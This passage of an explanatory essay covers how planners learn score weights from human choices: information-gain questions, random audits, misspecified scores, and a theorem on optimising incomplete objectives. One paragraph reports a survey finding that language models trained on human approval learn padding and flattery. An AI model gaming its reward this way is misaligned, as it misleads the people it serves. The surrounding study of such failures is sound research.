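expected information gain = uncertainty about the weights now − average uncertainty after the answer.

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. For each possible set of weights, the program multiplies that set's probability p by log₂(1/p), then adds the results. Entropy is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

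After the overseer chose B over A, the clinic's designer gave probabilities of 6%, 44% and 50% to ratios of 0.1, 0.3 and 1, an uncertainty of 1.26 bits. With the same model of inconsistent choices as before, the possible next questions compare as follows.

| Next question | Expected information gain |
|---|---|
| A or C? | 0.70 bits |
| B or C? | 0.65 bits |
| A or B again? | 0.22 bits |
| 98 patients and 9 hours, or 90 patients and 8 hours? | Under 0.001 bits |

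The last question, an ordinary day's choice, is nearly useless because the predicted answer is the same for all three ratios. Repeating the first question has some value, since the overseer may have made a mistake. The choice between A and C is the best question because an overseer with a ratio of 1 would almost certainly choose C, while one with a ratio of 0.3 would choose A 83% of the time.

An answer that is hard to predict may still provide no information about the weights. If both plans were identical, for example, the overseer would have to choose at random. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) therefore calculate information gain as the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the weights were known. For identical plans, the two uncertainties are equal, so the gain is zero.

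Their program shows a designer a few candidate sets of weights and asks which is best. In simulations with 20 questions, choosing questions by information gain worked substantially better than choosing them at random. The advantage grew as the questions went on, probably because random questions seldom address the little uncertainty that is left.

### Assisted reward design

He and Dragan applied the same idea to whole situations. Their program looks for edge cases during development, before designers run into them by accident:

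1. The designer writes weights that work in the situations seen so far.
2. The program updates its beliefs about the right weights, using the designer model from inverse reward design. It represents these beliefs by 500 sampled sets of weights and resamples them in proportion to how well they explain what the designer wrote.
3. It draws 64 new situations at random and estimates how much the designer's response to each would reduce its uncertainty.
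4. It shows the designer the situation with the greatest expected information gain.
5. The designer revises the weights to work there too, and the cycle repeats.

The third step takes the most computation. The program has to solve a planning problem for each of the 500 sets of weights in each of the 64 situations, and these 32,000 problems took about four minutes. To limit the computation, the program looks only one revision ahead and assumes that the designer's next weights will be exactly right.

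The designer can revise the weights to suit every situation so far or only the new one. The second appears easier. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, had people set weights for simulated tasks in both ways. Setting separate weights for each situation took 51.4% less time on average than finding one set that worked for all. A program then combined the separate weights, and the result had 69.8% less regret in new situations than the single set. The advantage was largest when each situation involved only some of the features.

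He and Dragan first tested their method on simulated designers whose true weights they knew. Over nine rounds, choosing the scenes with the greatest information gain led to lower regret in 500 new scenes than choosing scenes at random or choosing the most crowded ones (p < 0.05). Some of the most useful scenes looked easy. One had only two other cars on the road, but the current weights still made the car crash.

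He and Dragan then recruited 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who produced 36 sets of weights over four rounds with the three methods. Nobody knew the right weights this time, so they counted how often the car failed seven tests for faults such as collisions, speeding and leaving the road. The weights from the information-gain method caused the fewest failures on average. The experts also rated that method's scenes as more likely to be edge cases than the crowded scenes. This agrees with the simulations, but it is weaker evidence because there were only 36 sets of weights.

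The method can only propose situations that it can generate. He and Dragan warn that the designer may still miss serious failures if the development scenes differ drastically from those the car will encounter on the road.

### Trade-offs between norms

Designers may also want a program to learn several kinds of good behaviour and then ask people how to balance them. *MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) first learns a separate score from each expert's demonstrations, such as one for helping people and one for cleaning. It then learns how to weight these scores by repeatedly asking someone which of two behaviours they prefer.

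For each pair, the program calculates how much of its current belief each answer is expected to rule out. It picks the pair whose less informative answer rules out the most. This favours pairs where both answers are equally likely under the current belief. Unlike information gain, this rule gives its highest possible score to two identical behaviours, so it relies on the program finding pairs that differ.

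In one simulated task, an agent had to rescue six people and spend as much time as possible at a fire extinguisher. The simulated judge put rescue first. After 25 questions, the agent using the new method saved 5.76 people on average and spent 40 time steps at the extinguisher. After 1,000 questions, an older method that learned one score from comparisons alone saved 5.62 people and spent 12 steps there. But the new method also had 50 demonstrations and a ready-made score for using the extinguisher, so the difference isn't all due to better questions.

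A second task is a fairer test of question selection, because Peschl and colleagues changed only how the program chose its questions. An agent had to balance deliveries, helping people and cleaning. As the number of questions rose from 25 to 50, the agent's behaviour moved closer to the requested balance when the questions were selected, but further from it when they were random. Even with 30% of their answers replaced by random ones, selected questions did slightly better than random questions answered without errors. However, all the answers came from a program, and real people's mistakes are unlikely to be so evenly spread.

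### A planner whose code cannot be changed

Organisations often can't easily modify their planner, because changing the code is expensive or would require recertifying the system. *Nudging Automated Planners with Learned User Preferences* (Yaman, Eskridge and colleagues, 2024) describes LEAP, a system that learns what a mission expert wants and then adjusts the inputs and settings of an existing cargo-flight scheduler to match. If the expert cares most about punctuality, for example, LEAP adds a landing deadline and relaxes it by six hours at a time until the scheduler finds a plan.

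LEAP first used a strict order of priorities instead of weights. It compared plans on the most important feature and considered the next one only to break a tie. Such an order takes few questions to learn, because one choice among four plans can show which features come first. But the expert found it too rigid. If flight time came first, the system would delay cargo for days to save five minutes in the air.

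Yaman and colleagues therefore added exceptions, such as ignoring flight time when saving less than half an hour of it would cause more than a day's delay. When an expert moves a plan up or down LEAP's ranking, LEAP detects that an exception exists and prompts the expert directly for the thresholds. A series of comparisons could have found them, but the researchers thought this would frustrate experts who already had a number in mind. So a direct question is sometimes the most informative one, at least for someone who knows the units well.

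In automated tests on five missions, LEAP found plans that differed from the original scheduler's on three. On those three, its best plan always ranked first by the target preferences. These tests show that LEAP can steer the scheduler towards known preferences, but they don't measure how accurately it learns preferences from people. LEAP also can't adjust for both flight time and good rest stops at once, because the two adjustments conflict.

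### Choosing the situation and the plans together

Recent methods give the program more control over what people see. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had already applied the choice of situations to learning from demonstrations. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) chooses both a situation and two plans to compare in it. The program samples several very different sets of weights from its current beliefs, finds the best plan for each, and calculates the information gain for every pair of these plans. An outer search repeats this in different situations, moving towards those where the best pair is most informative.

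Each question therefore shows plans that somebody might want, which seems to make the questions easier to answer. Tung and colleagues asked 25 people to compare robot movements, with six questions per task. In one task, participants had to prefer movements that avoided carrying a cup of coffee above electronics. In the other, they had to prefer delivery routes that avoided asphalt.

| Method | Match with the right scores, coffee task | Match with the right scores, delivery task | Ease of choosing, out of 7 |
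|---|---|---|---|
| Situation and plans chosen together | 0.97 | 0.78 | 6.0 |
| Random plans in random situations | 0.75 | 0.57 | 4.5 |
| Variations on the current best guess | 0.51 | 0.38 | 5.0 |

The figures are medians, and 1 would be a perfect match. The difference between the first two methods on the coffee task was not statistically significant. The researchers told participants what to prefer, so the study shows that people can communicate a clear preference in six answers, but not how well the method would work for people who are still deciding what they prefer.

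Learning the weights is only a means to better plans. *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization* (Defresne, Mandi and Guns, 2025) compared three ways of choosing which computer configurations to show to simulated customers. It measured uncertainty about a plan by how much the plan's score varied across 25 estimates of the weights.

| Basis for choosing what to show | Final regret | Questions needed to bring regret below 10% |
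|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | 8.0% | 78 |
| Estimated quality only | 2.7% | 55 |
| Both | 2.2% | 50 |

The most uncertain plans may be ones the planner wouldn't choose under any reasonable weights, so it matters little exactly how bad they are. For the clinic, asking about closing for the day might reveal something about the weights, but the overseer's time would be better spent on plans the planner could plausibly choose.

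Defresne and colleagues also found that the two plans need to differ. On a routing task, they grouped similar plans and took the two plans in each pair from different groups. Without this step, 98.3% of the pairs came from the same group, and final regret rose from 0.5% to 13.5%. In *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences*, El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues (2026) similarly look for pairs that are uncertain and different from those people have already judged.

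Speed also matters if a person is waiting for the next question. Defresne and colleagues prepared 10,000 rough plans in advance, so selecting a question for a 20-stop route took 0.004 seconds, compared with 52 seconds for an older method that made new plans for each question.

A question can have a high average gain even if it will probably teach nothing. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) instead proposes choosing the feedback with the largest gain in the worst case. This is safer when the program's probabilities are unreliable, but it may exclude a question that would usually be very useful.

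### When random questions do as well

All these methods use earlier answers to decide what to ask next, so misleading answers may lead the program to use its remaining questions on the wrong uncertainties. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) examined this risk with simulated people who answered up to 50 questions. They compared random questions with two active selection methods. One was a Bayesian method based on information gain, and the other asked about the pair that was hardest to separate using its current weights.

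Keswani and colleagues measured how well the learned weights predicted each person's choices in 1,000 new comparisons. Active selection did better when preferences were stable and the score had the right form. The results were mixed when the researchers broke these assumptions.

| Problem | Active selection compared with random questions |
|---|---|
| Preferences change after 10 questions, with 5 features | Bayesian method recovers and moves ahead |
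| Preferences change after 20 or 30 questions, with 10 features | Often similar or worse for the remaining questions |
| People use if–then rules, with few features | Similar or worse |
| A few features affect each other's importance | Better after 30 questions |
| Many relevant features are missing | Little difference |
| People make more mistakes when options are close | Bayesian method better, even with many mistakes |
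| People's weights vary from one answer to the next | Usually no better |

Mistakes on close choices do little harm, probably because the Bayesian method already allows for them. Changes of mind are harder to handle because the program keeps treating the old answers as evidence. Keswani and colleagues suggest discarding early answers or giving them less importance, but the designer has to know that preferences are likely to change. The simulations don't measure how often real people make these mistakes or change their minds.

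The results with missing features show a more basic limit. Information gain measures uncertainty only about the weights in the program's model. If the clinic's score ignores how ill patients are, none of the weights represents the effect of illness, so selecting cases by information gain does not favour those that would reveal the omission, though a random case might.

### Bad decisions that look normal

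Many overseers will mainly see decisions that an alarm or a complaint flags. This is efficient if alarms and complaints catch most of the bad decisions. Otherwise, the overseers' corrections give a distorted picture of the planner's mistakes.

Suppose the clinic's software flags any plan with a wait of more than 24 hours. Out of 1,000 plans, it flags 20, and the overseer rejects 15 of them. Another 49 plans are bad because they leave out too many patients to save a little waiting, but nobody reviews these because their waits are short. All the corrections the program receives are therefore evidence for giving waiting more weight. As the designer raises w2, long waits become rarer and the flags stop. But a higher w2 also makes the planner more likely to leave patients out, so that problem may get worse while the drop in flags looks like improvement.

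Mindermann and colleagues illustrate a related problem with a program that buys plane tickets. Their traveller would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. The program first picks a cheap flight with a stopover, so the traveller adds a penalty for stopovers. The program then picks the right flight, and the traveller considers the job done. The traveller has forgotten to penalise overnight flights, because the program never wrongly picked one in testing. The next ticket the program buys is for a cheap overnight flight.

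Active selection can uncover some of these faults. In Mindermann and colleagues' example, the program detects that it has no evidence about overnight flights and generates a question about them. Similarly, the scenes that He and Dragan's experts rated most strongly as edge cases passed all seven tests, so an alarm based on those tests would have missed them. In several of these scenes, the car narrowly avoided a collision.

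But a program can show people only behaviour that it can generate and describe. In Peschl and colleagues' delivery task, the agent was also supposed to avoid breaking vases. The older method, which drew its questions from what the agent was already doing, failed to learn this for two of the three balances tested. Peschl and colleagues suspect that the questions rarely included behaviour that broke fewer vases, so the judge had little chance to favour it.

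### Adding random audits

As a simple safeguard, the overseer can review a random sample of unflagged decisions. If the clinic audits 10% of its 980 unflagged plans, the overseer will see 98, including about five of the 49 bad ones. The chance of finding none is below 1%. Each audited plan represents ten, so if the overseer finds five bad plans, the clinic can estimate that the alarm missed about 50. Flagged cases and cases chosen for information gain don't allow such a simple estimate, because the program picked them for being unusual.

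Random audits are poor at finding rare faults. If only one unflagged plan in 1,000 were bad, 98 audits would have less than a 10% chance of including one. Even if all 98 audited plans were fine, the true rate of bad plans could still be 2% or 3%. The clinic still needs alarms for known dangers, and it needs to actively select rare situations where plausible weights would lead to different plans.

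The program also has to account for how each case reached the overseer. If it learns from all the reviewed plans equally, the 20 flagged plans will have far more influence than their share of the clinic's work justifies. Counting each audited plan ten times corrects this on average, but a careless verdict on one of them then counts ten times too. If there are few audits, it may be better to use them only to check the weights, and to investigate when the overseer rejects more plans than expected.

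What the overseer sees during an audit matters as much as how many plans they review. A plan with 96 patients and a 10-hour wait looks normal on its own, and the overseer may approve it without realising that more patients would have been seen under another plan. The program should show each audited plan beside a strong alternative, such as the best plan under another plausible set of weights. It should also let the overseer reject both and explain why, since the reason may be missing from both sets of weights.

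## What if the fault is not in the weights?

Suppose the clinic asks its overseer why they rejected plan A, and the reason is that the same village has had the longest wait every week this month. The overseer would accept a 30-hour wait if the villages took turns.

The clinic's score depends only on the number of patients seen and the longest wait, not on which village waits. A program that can change only the weights can't represent the overseer's reason, but it will still change them.

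### Learning the wrong lesson

Suppose a plan D visits the villages in a different order. Under D, the clinic sees one fewer patient than under A, and the 30-hour wait falls on a village that has not had the longest wait this month.

| Plan | Patients seen | Longest wait | Same village again? | Score with w2 = 0.1 | Score with w2 = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 30 hours | Yes | 97 | 91 |
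| B | 96 | 10 hours | Yes | 95 | 93 |
| D | 99 | 30 hours | No | 96 | 90 |

The overseer would have chosen D, but the program showed only A and B. The overseer picked B because a shorter wait would at least help the village, and the program raised w2 to 0.3. The planner now chooses B, which leaves out three more patients than D, and the same village still waits longest. The new weight also applies in months when the villages have taken turns, so the planner will leave out four patients to avoid a 30-hour wait that the overseer doesn't mind.

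No positive weights would make the planner choose D, because A has the same longest wait and sees one more patient. The score needs a third feature, such as the number of earlier weeks this month in which the same village had the longest wait. That number is 3 for A and B and 0 for D. If each repeat subtracts one point and w2 stays at 0.1, A scores 94, B scores 92 and D scores 96, so the designer's original weights may have been fine.

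Robots can learn the wrong lesson in the same way. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who pushes a robot arm away because it is carrying a cup too close to their body. The robot's score has a feature for distance from the table but none for distance from people. The push also happens to move the cup nearer the table, so the robot infers that the person wants the cup lower. When 12 people corrected a real robot arm, even corrections aimed at a feature outside the score noticeably changed the features inside it, so a robot that learned from every correction would have acquired preferences that nobody meant to express.

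### Wrong weights, wrong measures and wrong scope

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, divide faulty scores into three types:

- **Misweighting:** the score includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong relative importance. A traffic score might count both commuting time and carbon emissions but give emissions too little weight.
- **Wrong ontology:** the score uses different considerations to capture the same idea, such as average speed in place of average commuting time.
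- **Wrong scope:** the score measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a period. A city that monitors speeds only on highways may push congestion onto local streets.

The clinic's problem lies outside the weights, whether we call it one of scope or of ontology. It could be scope, because the score covers one week at a time and the unfairness appears only over a month. It could also be ontology, because the longest wait is a poor measure of how fairly the clinic treats the villages.

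Pan and colleagues tested nine faulty scores in simulations of traffic, COVID-19 restrictions, insulin treatment and an Atari game. For each faulty score, they trained programs of different sizes using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a high score. They then measured the results with a "true" score that they had not used in training.

| Type of fault | Faulty scores tested | Cases where the true score fell |
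|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong ontology | 4 | 3 |
| Wrong scope | 1 | 1 |

In one traffic simulation, the true goal was a short average commute, but the faulty score rewarded a high average speed. Small programs let a car merge onto the highway, which briefly slowed the traffic. Larger programs stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because most cars were already on the highway, but left the car's passengers stuck.

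The COVID-19 score accounted for harm to health and the economy but not for political harm. Larger programs imposed restrictions early, while few people were in intensive care. This kept both illness and the average level of restrictions low, but the public might not have tolerated strict rules with so little visible illness. In the insulin simulation, larger programs reduced the patient's health risk but used so much insulin that treatment cost more overall, even after allowing for fewer emergency visits at $1,350 each. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure for a patient who needs the cheapest treatment, though a richer patient might call it a success.

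Nine hand-picked faults are too few to show how often each type does harm. The line between harmful and harmless faults is also unclear. In the Atari game, Pan and colleagues count the misweighted score as harmless when they vary the program's size, but training for longer eventually lowered the true score. Still, it is plausible that leaving out a consideration usually does more damage than weighting it slightly wrong.

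Checking that the faulty score generally rises and falls with the true one does not rule out harm. In most of these simulations the two scores were positively correlated across runs, but several programs still did worse on the true score as they improved on the faulty one.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem on a larger scale in language models. It surveys cases in which training raised a model's score but not the quality people wanted. For example, people tend to approve of long and agreeable answers, so training on their approval can produce padding and flattery. Wang and colleagues propose that this happens because a single score compresses the many things people want from an answer, and so gives the same number to answers that differ in important ways. Stronger optimisation is then more likely to find bad answers that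 score well.

The survey doesn't test this hypothesis, which is a way of organising the evidence, but the hypothesis fits the clinic well. The planner gives the same score to all plans with 100 patients and a 30-hour wait, whichever village waits. If the best-scoring plan always leaves one remote village until last, a better search will find that plan more reliably.

### When leaving something out becomes very costly

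How bad can the result get? Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, answer this with a mathematical model of a machine that optimises an incomplete score. The model makes these assumptions:

1. People care about L attributes of the world, and more of each is always better.
2. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another.
3. Each attribute has a minimum below which it cannot fall.
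4. The machine's score includes only J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and rises with each of them.
5. The machine keeps changing the world until its score is as high as possible, or goes on raising it without limit.

In their example, a website's designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four amounts, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the website's score includes only revenue and quality. If the site starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, optimisation might go like this:

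| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Website's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The website's score rises throughout, while the true value rises at first and then falls below where it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that every pair of attributes eventually led to a loss.

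The loss stops at 14.1 here because pushing diversity below zero would free no more resources. Their main theorem says when there is no such limit. For any level of true value u, consider all the feasible states of the world that are worth at least u. Suppose this set is compact for every u, which roughly means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than u. Then optimising any incomplete score will eventually push the true value below any level you name, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The proof has four steps:

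1. Among the feasible states worth at least u, one has the highest machine score. Compactness guarantees that this state exists.
2. From that state, lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise an included one. This is possible if the omitted attribute has not reached its minimum.
3. The machine's score goes up, because it includes the attribute that rose and not the one that fell.
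4. The machine can therefore score higher than it does in any state worth at least u. As it approaches its highest possible score, it must enter states worth less than u.

The theorem's converse also holds. If the sets are not all compact, a machine can optimise at least one incomplete score without this guaranteed loss.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under some further conditions, diminishing returns are enough to make the sets compact. Diminishing returns means that the more the machine has of an attribute, the less value each further unit adds for the resources it uses. If a person valued two goods equally and gaining one unit of the first always meant losing one unit of the second, a machine could swap them forever without changing the total value. In the website example, by contrast, a small gain in revenue reduces diversity only a little at first but a lot near the end.

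The assumption that scores leave things out is easy to believe, because the business students named fewer than half of their relevant objectives even for a decision they knew well. The other assumptions are less secure. A clinic has a limited number of possible plans and a month a limited number of weeks, so the harm to one village can't grow without limit. A planner may also stop long before it finds the highest score.

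Optimizing the included attributes doesn't always make the omitted ones worse. In an Atari game that Pan and colleagues studied, one faulty score rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the true goal was to earn points. Larger programs survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which also earned points. The theorem is therefore more useful as a warning about the direction in which outcomes tend to move than as a forecast of how bad they will get.

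### Revising the score before it does harm

People can change a score while the machine is running. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add regular reviews, at which a person can keep the score, replace it or switch the machine off. Reviews alone guarantee nothing, because between them the machine might destroy a huge amount of diversity to gain a tiny amount of revenue. In the worst case, the best the person can do is switch it off immediately.

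The result improves if the machine never wastes resources, so that it lowers omitted attributes only to raise included ones. The person then needs to know each attribute's sensitivity:

sensitivity = value gained from a small increase ÷ resources used by that increase.

At each review, the person sets the score to include the attributes with the highest sensitivities. The machine then moves resources from attributes that currently matter less to ones that matter more. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, close enough to the current state, any change that raises the machine's score also raises true value. If the machine moves slowly enough to stay that close until the next review, the person can repeat the process and keep improving the outcome.

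In the website example, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its amount. At the start, this is 0.5 for revenue and quality but only 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers were right to include the first two. When all four amounts reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the true value is 20, the highest possible, so the person should stop the machine. The original score was a good guide for the first half of the process but a bad one afterwards, although nobody's values had changed.

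Regular reviews don't guarantee the best outcome. To guarantee it, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also require the machine to leave every omitted attribute unchanged, which they acknowledge is hard when those attributes are numerous and unknown.

The reviews may be just as hard to get right. The person in the model sees the whole state of the world and knows how much every attribute matters, including those missing from the score. The clinic's overseer sees only one weekly plan at a time and could easily miss that the same village keeps waiting. A monthly list of waits by village would make the pattern obvious, whereas reviewing the same two numbers more often would not.

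### A compromise that no weights select

Sometimes the score includes everything that matters and still can't represent what people want. Suppose a nurse can make ten visits in one village or ten in another. Splitting the day between them adds travel time, so the nurse can make only four visits in each. The three plans are worth (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), and the overseer prefers the split because both villages get visits.

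No non-negative weights will select it. If the weights are w1 and w2, and at least one is positive, the scores are

10w1, 10w2 and 4w1 + 4w2.

The larger of the first two scores is at least their average, 5w1 + 5w2. This is more than 4w1 + 4w2, so one of the lopsided plans always scores highest.

Neither lopsided plan is better than the compromise for both villages, but the compromise loses because it lies below the straight line that joins the other two plans on a graph. The midpoint of that line is (5, 5), so a compromise of (6, 6) would lie above it and win with equal weights.

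A learning program can go badly wrong here because no non-negative weights satisfy both judgements, though some satisfy each one alone. Preferring (4, 4) to (10, 0) requires w2 to be more than 1.5 times w1, while preferring (4, 4) to (0, 10) requires w1 to be more than 1.5 times w2.

The preference perceptron would move the weights in the direction of each correction, (−6, +4) after one judgement and (+4, −6) after the other, so each pair of corrections lowers both weights. If they start at (1, 1), the step size is 0.1 and the planner picks a lopsided plan whenever there is a tie, both weights reach −0.2 after 12 corrections. The planner then chooses the compromise, as the overseer wished, but only because it involves the fewest visits, and it would choose a plan with no visits if one were available.

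### Curved scores, minimum levels and priorities

One remedy is to give each further visit to a village less value than the last. If the score adds up the square root of each village's visits, a lopsided plan scores about 3.2 and the compromise scores 4. The score is still additive, but each village's contribution is no longer proportional to its number of visits.

The compromise wins only if the curve bends enough. If the designer raises the number of visits to the power of 0.9, the lopsided plans still win, by 7.9 to 7.0. The power has to be below about 0.76. The overseer's judgement is therefore evidence about the shape of the curve, just as earlier judgements were evidence about the ratio of the weights.

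The designer also has to decide when to apply the curve, which matters for the village that always waits longest. An example is the difference between a month in which one village waits 30 hours in each of four weeks and a month in which four villages wait 30 hours once each.

| How the score penalises waiting | Same village every week | A different village each week |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the hours | 120 | 120 |
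| Square each week's wait, then add | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| Add up each village's hours, square the totals, then add | 14,400 | 3,600 |

Only the last method separates the two months. A heavier penalty on long waits in any single week does nothing about repetition.

Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, show that some problems need more than one timescale. In their example, three workers share tasks involving toxic substances. On the most toxic task, the most skilled worker absorbs an average daily dose of 17.5, compared with 28 and 56 for the others. Harm rises steeply around a daily dose of 25 and around a monthly total of 400. Judged by daily doses alone, the most skilled worker should do the task every day, but that worker's total would reach 525 after 30 days. Sharing the task lowers that total but exposes the others to dangerous daily doses. Mertens and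 colleagues argue that standard methods handle one timescale at a time and so can miss either danger.

Some curves are easy to combine with the learning methods described earlier. Mertens and colleagues point out that when the curve applies at each step, the designer can add the curved quantity to the score as a new feature. The program can then learn its weight as usual.

Minimum levels are simpler. If the clinic requires at least three visits to each village, only the compromise remains. It could also forbid any village from having the longest wait more than twice a month. An overseer can often state such a limit directly, without many comparisons. But a plan that just misses the limit is rejected however good it is otherwise, and the planner needs a fallback for weeks when no plan meets the limit.

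The clinic could also use a strict order of priorities, as the cargo-flight system LEAP first did. Putting one village first would select a lopsided plan. If the clinic instead first compares how many visits the worse-served village gets, it would select the compromise, which gives that village 4 visits rather than 0. But this ordering would also rank (4, 4) above (3, 100), which few overseers would want, and the cargo expert disliked the same rigidity.

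Designers can combine these remedies, for instance by setting a low minimum and using a curved score above it. But each remedy adds numbers that somebody has to choose or learn, and some moral philosophers doubt that any additive score is adequate.

### Signs that a feature is missing

The clearest sign that the fault is not in the weights is a set of judgements that no acceptable weights can satisfy, such as the overseer's two preferences for the compromise. A single choice can be enough. If the overseer picks D over A, they choose fewer patients without shortening the longest wait.

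A program that allows for mistakes by the overseer may not detect a fault outside the weights. With w1 and β both set to 1, the logistic model gives the overseer a 27% chance of choosing D over A by accident. The chance of five such accidents in a row is about 0.1%, so repeated, similar "mistakes" are worth investigating before the program treats them as noise.

Bobu and colleagues turn this idea into a measure of how well a robot can explain a correction. They compare the person's push with the gentlest push that would have had the same effect on the features in the score:

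β = k / (2 × (strength of the actual push² − strength of the gentlest push²)),

where k is the number of joints the person can push. Suppose k is 7 and the actual push has a squared strength of 10. If the gentlest push has a squared strength of 9, β is 3.5, and the person was probably trying to change those features. If it is only 2, β is about 0.4. Someone who merely wanted the cup closer to the table could have pushed it straight down, so they probably wanted something else.

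The robot uses β to estimate the probability that the correction concerns a known feature, and changes its weights less when this probability is low. Bobu and colleagues tested the method with 12 people who corrected a robot in four tasks. Cautious learning led to significantly lower regret than learning fully from every correction when the score lacked the feature people were correcting (p = 0.001), but there was no significant difference when the score included it. Participants also reported less unintended learning with cautious learning. The study was small, most participants had technical backgrounds, and they corrected only simple movements, so it shows that the method can work but not how well it would work elsewhere.

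*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to complete demonstrations. The program estimates the weights and β together. If β is low for every set of weights, the program treats the person's behaviour as something its score can't explain. It can then stop and ask, or ignore the correction.

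Ignoring the correction would keep the clinic's w2 from rising for the wrong reason, but the village would keep waiting. Asking the overseer seems much better when they are available. Bobu and colleagues also warn that a single correction may fit some set of weights by chance, especially when the score has many features. More varied corrections make this less likely, because eventually no set of weights fits them all.

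Pan and colleagues tried to detect faults from the planner's behaviour instead. Their detectors compared a program's actions with those of a trusted program that performed acceptably. Across five tests, the detectors rated a bad program as more suspicious than a good one between 45% and 89% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one test. The detectors may be useful as an extra check, but a clinic couldn't rely on them.

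### Finding out what is missing

Low confidence shows that something is wrong, but not what. A person can often explain the problem, as the clinic's overseer did, but a program can also suggest possible explanations.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) looks for features that people failed to demonstrate clearly. If people care about a feature and attend to it, its value should vary little between demonstrations. If it varies widely, they may not care about it, or they may have been too busy with something else to attend to it. The paper's program simulates both situations to learn how much variation to expect, then names the uncertain features and requests new demonstrations that take them into account. These targeted requests recovered people's preferences better than random requests did.

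The same test could help the clinic if it still has the plans its staff drew up by hand. If the longest wait rarely fell on the same village twice in a row, even when that would have saved time, the staff were probably avoiding repeats on purpose.

A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaces the new demonstrations with choices between two movements. The method keeps what the program learned about clearly demonstrated features and discards what it learned about the unclear ones, so the most informative questions are then about the unclear features. In simulations, the learned scores led to results 13% better than a standard method's after five questions and 11% better after ten. In a study with 12 people, telling participants which feature to focus on also improved learning and made the questions easier.

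Such focused questions can fail to show how to balance one feature against the others. This is why performance with these explanations improved quickly and then declined in simulations where only one feature was unclear. One participant was also unsure how much priority to give the feature. The clinic could learn from such questions that repeated waits are bad and still not know how many patients to leave out to prevent one repeated wait. It would also need an ordinary trade-off question, such as a choice between A and D.

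Both methods assume that the missing feature is already on a list of candidates. A language model can help write the list, but if no person or model suggests repeated waits, neither method will check for them.

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, call a score misspecified if a plan that is optimal by that score breaks any expectation people have of what the planner will do. This includes cases where the designer's values are clear but their picture of the world is wrong. The clinic's nurse always starts from the same depot, but suppose the designer believes that the nurse starts each week at a different end of the valley. The designer would then expect the longest wait to rotate by itself and see no reason to include it in the score.

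Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that sometimes no score works in both the designer's imagined world and the real one. In their example, one switch leads a robot to safety and the other to danger, and the designer has confused the two. Any score the designer would approve therefore rewards pressing the dangerous switch. The example depends on the score rewarding actions, because a score that could reward reaching safety directly would work in both worlds. This is a good reason to score outcomes where possible.

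Their program works out the designer's likely expectations from the score:

1. It finds the situations that every optimal plan would reach in the world as the designer imagines it. The designer may want these.
2. It finds the situations that no optimal plan would reach there. The designer may want to avoid these.
3. It searches for a plan in the real world that meets all these possible expectations.
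4. If it can't find one, it asks about the expectations that stand in the way, for example whether it really needs to avoid a certain situation.

For the clinic, the program might prompt the designer to say whether the same village may have the longest wait four weeks in a row. The designer could answer immediately, despite never having thought to write down a rule about this.

In small simulated grid worlds, the program needed to ask between 1 and 14 questions on average, depending on the task. A simplified version of inverse reward design broke between about one and six expectations on average, but the comparison is uneven because that method could not ask questions. The new method also assumes that the designer's beliefs about the world are known in advance, which would be difficult to establish in practice.

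Asking about expectations can also reveal that the score is fine but the planner's data are wrong, in which case the remedy is to correct the data. For example, a simulation error affected the weights for allocating donor lungs in the United States.

Even a good explanation doesn't always justify a new feature, because with enough features a designer can fit almost any set of judgements, including careless ones. The clinic should check whether counting repeated waits also predicts the overseer's choices in months that weren't used in deciding to add the feature. If it doesn't, the overseer may have had some other reason, or may judge similar cases differently from one month to the next.

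## What happened when weights were used to allocate organs?

The clinic is hypothetical, but since 9 March 2023 the United States has used a weighted sum to decide who gets the first offer of a donor lung. The designers collected judgements about priorities, simulated the consequences and monitored the results. They still made a serious mistake, which took four months to discover.

### One score for each patient

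The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for distributing organs under a federal contract. Its older rules sorted patients into classes, for example by blood type and by distance from the donor hospital. Everyone in a higher class came before everyone in a lower one, however ill those in the lower class were. This strict order of priorities had the same rigidity that the cargo-flight expert disliked.

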